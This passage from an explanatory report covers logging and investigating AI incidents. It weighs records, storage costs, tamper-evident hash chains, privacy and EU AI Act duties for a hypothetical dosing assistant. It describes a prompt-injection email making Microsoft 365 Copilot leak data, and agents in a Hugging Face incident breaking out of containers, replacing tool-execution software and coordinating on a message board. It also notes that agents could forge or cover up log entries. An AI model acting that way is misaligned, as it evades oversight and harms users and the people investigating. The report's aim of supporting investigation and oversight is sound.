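| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact version, temperature, random seed, public documentation | Training details and a log of changes to each version |
| Tools | Which tools the agent had, their versions and what they could do | Each call and result, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

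For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have access to the same model version in the same "runtime environment".

Logging every component matters because the model may not receive everything a tool returned. A coding agent might fail to fix a bug because the software around it passed on only some of the error messages. The model's own log would then show a reasonable response to incomplete information.

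The proposal's example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. The model's reasoning might have helped answer that, and the change log would have helped outsiders judge the fix.

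This would be enough to investigate most of the causes in the dosing case, but not a hardware fault. The list doesn't include chip identity, hardware errors or token probabilities. Suppose the company followed the proposal fully and 1,000 replays all returned the correct dose. Investigators might suspect a chip, but they would have 10,000 to check. Testing each one 150 times, as an intermittent fault can require, would take 1.5 million runs. Adding a field for chip identity would reduce that to 150 runs on each chip that handled the session.

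The omission is understandable, since the proposal is about agents' behaviour and states that its list of causes is incomplete. But it means a company could adopt the whole list and still not know whether to replace a chip or withdraw the model.

### What 10 million sessions would take to store

Suppose a dosing session contains 5,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 500, mostly in its chain of thought. Suppose also that the model has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token, and that each number takes up two bytes. These internal numbers are called activations. Saving one set per layer would take

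5,000 tokens × 80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 6.6 gigabytes

per session. The other fields are far smaller:

| What the company saves | Per session | For 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Versions, settings, seed, chips, times and batch sizes | 2 KB | 20 GB |
| All 5,000 tokens, at 4 bytes each | 20 KB | 200 GB |
| Saved memory and the state of tools (a guess) | 20 KB | 200 GB |
| Probabilities of 20 tokens at each written position, including the chosen one | 80 KB | 800 GB |
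| Fingerprints of internal calculations, using Ong and colleagues' method | 4 KB | 40 GB |
| Probabilities of all 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each written position | 100 MB | 1,000 TB |
| Activations | 6.6 GB | 66,000 TB |

The first five rows add up to 126 kilobytes per session, or about 1.3 terabytes for all 10 million sessions. Large cloud companies charge roughly $20 per terabyte a month, so storing these rows would cost about $25 a month, while storing the activations would cost about $1.3 million a month. Backups, security and staff would add to the cost of the smaller record, but the price of disk space isn't a good reason for a company to refuse to keep it.

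The company can leave out the activations with little loss, because investigators can recompute them from the saved tokens and check the results against the fingerprints. Most tokens have no fingerprint, so the company might add one at the token that sets the dose.

Agent sessions take more space to record. If a session runs to 5 million tokens, as some did in the attack on Hugging Face, its text takes up 20 megabytes and its activations 6.6 terabytes. The company should save each token only once. If it saved the whole context at every step, it would store much of the same text hundreds of times for an agent that took 1,000 steps.

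### A permanent record and a temporary one

The company could keep a small record of every session permanently, and a detailed one for several months unless something locks it against deletion.

The permanent record would contain the first row of the table, the dose the assistant returned, and hashes of the context and the output. This comes to roughly 20 gigabytes a month, or 2.4 terabytes after ten years. The detailed record would contain the next four rows. Six months of it would take up about 7.4 terabytes and cost about $150 a month.

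A lock would stop the system from deleting a session's detailed record. Events that could trigger it include:

- a complaint, or a nurse correcting the dose
- a dose above the usual maximum for the drug
- a pharmacy refusing the order
- a patient's death or unexpected transfer to intensive care soon after a dose
- a warning from an automated monitor

The assistant itself shouldn't decide, since a copy that misreads a dose will probably see nothing wrong with it.

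The lock should also cover some ordinary sessions, because investigators need them for comparison. Each chip handles about 33 sessions a day, so saving everything else that one chip did on the day of the overdose would take about 4 megabytes. The company could also permanently keep the detailed records of one session in 1,000, chosen at random. That would add just over a gigabyte a month and let investigators estimate how often decimal commas appear in ordinary use.

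A locked record is also of little use if nobody can run the model. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. Restricting a dangerous model makes sense, but Wijk and colleagues then couldn't query it to test how it behaved in other situations. The lock should therefore also cover the weights and software, and prevent staff from resetting or discarding the chips. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up only 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

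Companies sometimes notice harm quickly, but it can also surface long after the session. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the run three minutes later. In the Hugging Face incident, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 incident until August, so a six-month buffer would probably have deleted the record shortly before anyone looked for it.

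A hospital could face the same delay if a reviewer noticed a pattern of overdoses only at the end of the year. Investigators could still use the permanent record to find which version and chips had handled each session. They could also try to rebuild the context from the patient's file and the archived system prompt, then hash the result. If it matched the saved hash, they would know they had exactly what the copy had read. A single wrong character would change the hash, so this would work for a short dosing session but probably not for an agent that had spent all day browsing the web.

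### Making changes to the log visible

A company under suspicion controls the evidence against it, and an intruder or the AI agent itself may sometimes be able to access the log. Rein argues that developers should treat agents' transcripts as untrusted input and the systems that record them as security-critical infrastructure.

One protection is a hash chain. The logger hashes each new record together with the previous hash:

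hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here, rₙ is the nth record, hₙ is its hash and H is the hash function. If someone later changes record 500 from "5 mg" to "0.5 mg", hash 500 and every hash after it no longer match.

An intruder who controls the whole log could alter a record and recompute every later hash so that the chain still looks intact. To guard against this, the company can send the latest hash every ten minutes to an outside body that stores it with the time. At 10 million sessions a month, each 32-byte hash would cover about 2,300 new sessions, and checking the log against the outside copy would reveal any later change to them. An intruder could still alter new records undetected before the company sends the next hash.

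If the logger arranges the hashes in a tree instead of a single line, it can also prove that one session belongs to the sealed log without revealing the others. For 10 million sessions, the proof needs about 24 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. The hospital could give investigators the fatal session and this proof while keeping its other patients' records private.

The model must not be able to reach the logger. Agents in the Hugging Face incident broke out of their containers (the closed environments they ran in) and replaced part of the system that carried out tool calls. If that system had held the key for signing the log, the agents could have used it to sign false entries. The logger should run on a separate machine that accepts new records but has no command for changing old ones, and no agent should have credentials for that machine.

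A separate logger would also have helped by recording the time of each action, which takes about eight bytes. When hundreds of agents are exchanging messages, the order of events helps show which agent influenced which. The transcripts Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them all in the time available. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

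The investigators also had to rely partly on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed no sign of redaction. If hashes had been sent to an outside body in July, the investigators could have checked that the files matched what the logger originally recorded.

A hash chain proves only that nobody changed a record after the logger wrote it. If a software bug writes "0.5 mg" in the log while sending 5 mg to the pharmacy, the chain will preserve the wrong number, so investigators still need the pharmacy's own records. A chain also can't reveal a session that never reached the logger. The hospitals could look for missing sessions by comparing the number of logged doses with the number of orders the pharmacy received.

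### Patients' privacy and companies' secrets

The most useful records for investigators would also contain detailed information about every patient, so a breach could expose millions of prescriptions and whatever the nurses typed. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, which would be longer for riskier uses, and extending it if an investigation needs them. They cite Anthropic's policy as of 2025 of keeping business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers had agreements under which Anthropic or OpenAI normally stored nothing.

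An agreement like that protects privacy but could make a death impossible to investigate. The hospital could solve much of this problem by keeping the detailed record, since it already holds the patients' files. The developer would keep the permanent record, which contains no readable patient text. But a plain hash isn't completely private, because someone who suspects that a short record contains a certain sentence can hash the sentence and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but the hospital would need to keep that value for investigators.

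Removing names before storage can also make the replay less accurate. If a privacy filter replaces "Müller" with "PATIENT", the model will receive different tokens, and the failure rate may change. A filter that tidies number formats could erase the decimal comma. It's safer to encrypt the exact record and limit who can open it.

European data-protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. It allows exceptions, including for legal duties and legal claims, which would cover many locked records but probably wouldn't justify keeping every session forever. A company can delete a session without breaking the hash chain if the logger encrypts each session with a separate key and builds the chain from the encrypted versions. Destroying a session's key then makes that session permanently unreadable and leaves the chain intact.

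Disclosing this data could also expose trade secrets. A rival could use token probabilities to help train an imitation of the model, and details of chips and routing might help an attacker. Companies therefore have good reasons not to publish these fields or send them to every customer, but they can still save the data and show it to investigators under a confidentiality agreement.

### What EU law requires, and from when

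The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and accidents for "high-risk" AI systems. This category includes AI in many medical devices and certain stand-alone uses in areas such as hiring and policing.

| Article | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, meaning the companies that put the system on the market | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life |
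| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different |
| 26 | Organisations that use the system, such as hospitals | Keep the logs they control for at least six months, and immediately report a serious incident to the provider and then the authorities |
| 73 | Providers | Report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if somebody has died, or within 2 days if it is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |

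These are maximum time limits, since under Article 73 a provider should generally report as soon as it establishes a likely link. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Article 12 lists purposes for logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields they must contain. A provider could probably comply without saving the random seed, token probabilities or chip identity. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where the logs must at least include certain fields, among them the times of use and the input data that led to a match.

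Article 73 also requires a provider to investigate after reporting an incident. During that investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that might affect later efforts to find the cause. In the dosing case, retraining the only copy of the model could destroy evidence. The company could avoid most of the conflict between protecting patients and preserving evidence by saving the weights, software and settings first. It could also protect patients without changing the model's answers by adding a maximum-dose check outside the model.

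Most of these duties don't apply yet, because Articles 12, 19 and 26 are among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before those rules would have started. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

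It is less clear when Article 73 takes effect. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to duties that the amendment didn't substantially move, according to ComplexDiscovery, a site that covers legal technology. Article 73 may contain one of those duties, since it is in a different chapter from the other three. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a provider could argue that there is nothing to report until the rules defining those systems apply.

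The duty to report a death involving the dosing assistant might not depend on that argument. If the assistant is a medical device, the AI Act leaves reports of deaths to the EU's medical-device rules, which already apply. Those rules also set a ten-day limit for reporting a death, and they restrict altering the device before telling the authorities.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice, cited by Ezell and colleagues, asked them to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", along with its root cause. Good records matter more under that wording, because a developer that saved very little could truthfully report that it can't reconstruct much.

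### Who gets to see the record

Investigators outside a company usually see only what it agrees to show them. Three arrangements from 2026 gave them quite different access:

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | AISI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | The attack on Hugging Face | Four break-ins during cyber tests | Mythos 5's attack during an AISI test |
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, with an option to extend | Close cooperation between the two groups during the investigation |
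| Transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 July or later | Wide access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period | Unredacted for a few researchers on each side, redacted for a larger group |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information | Both groups shared and discussed their findings |

For the first two visits of the inquiry at OpenAI, the company supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it added 1,196 chosen with a simple search for use of the agents' message board. Wijk and colleagues revised their report significantly as they received more data. A sample chosen for signs of an attack helps investigators learn how the attack worked. It can't show how many agents joined the board without taking part in the attack, so investigators should be able to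 choose their own sample.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. They left out whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Answers to those questions would show how far a shared flaw extends. The investigators could describe in considerable detail what these agents had done, but they could not find out what other copies of the main model might do, because that was outside their scope and they lacked access to the model.

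OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. Investigators therefore need a way to pay for analysis as well as access to records.

Critics object to any investigation that depends on a company's consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the incident, and that the only people known to have examined it did so at OpenAI's discretion. The experts want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony, working with outside experts such as METR.

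The investigators' own account partly supports this objection. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating the report. They stand by their findings. An investigator with legal powers would worry less about being invited back. But a company that expects a hostile inquiry may record less unless the law also requires it to keep the data.

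How much a developer's right to redact limits an outside review varies from case to case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of an internal risk assessment by Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had based them partly on redacted evidence. Readers therefore at least know that they can't check much of the reasoning, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement.

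METR has proposed broader terms for serious incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to keep track of all such incidents and have independent researchers lead or closely review the investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct events
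- interview staff
- search the training data for similar behaviour
- if possible, have parts of the training data removed and test a model trained without them

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Its agreement with Anthropic is closer to these terms than the visits to OpenAI were. Järviniemi and colleagues were already able to run Mythos 5 in many altered versions of the incident, and they based all their results on unredacted transcripts.

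These proposals are mainly about why a model misbehaved, so they don't mention access to chips or serving software, which investigators would also need after a fatal overdose. The hospitals could ask for all of this in their contract with the company before they start using the assistant, when they would have much more bargaining power than after a patient had died. The contract could specify who can order a lock, who holds the keys and how soon investigators can run the saved model.
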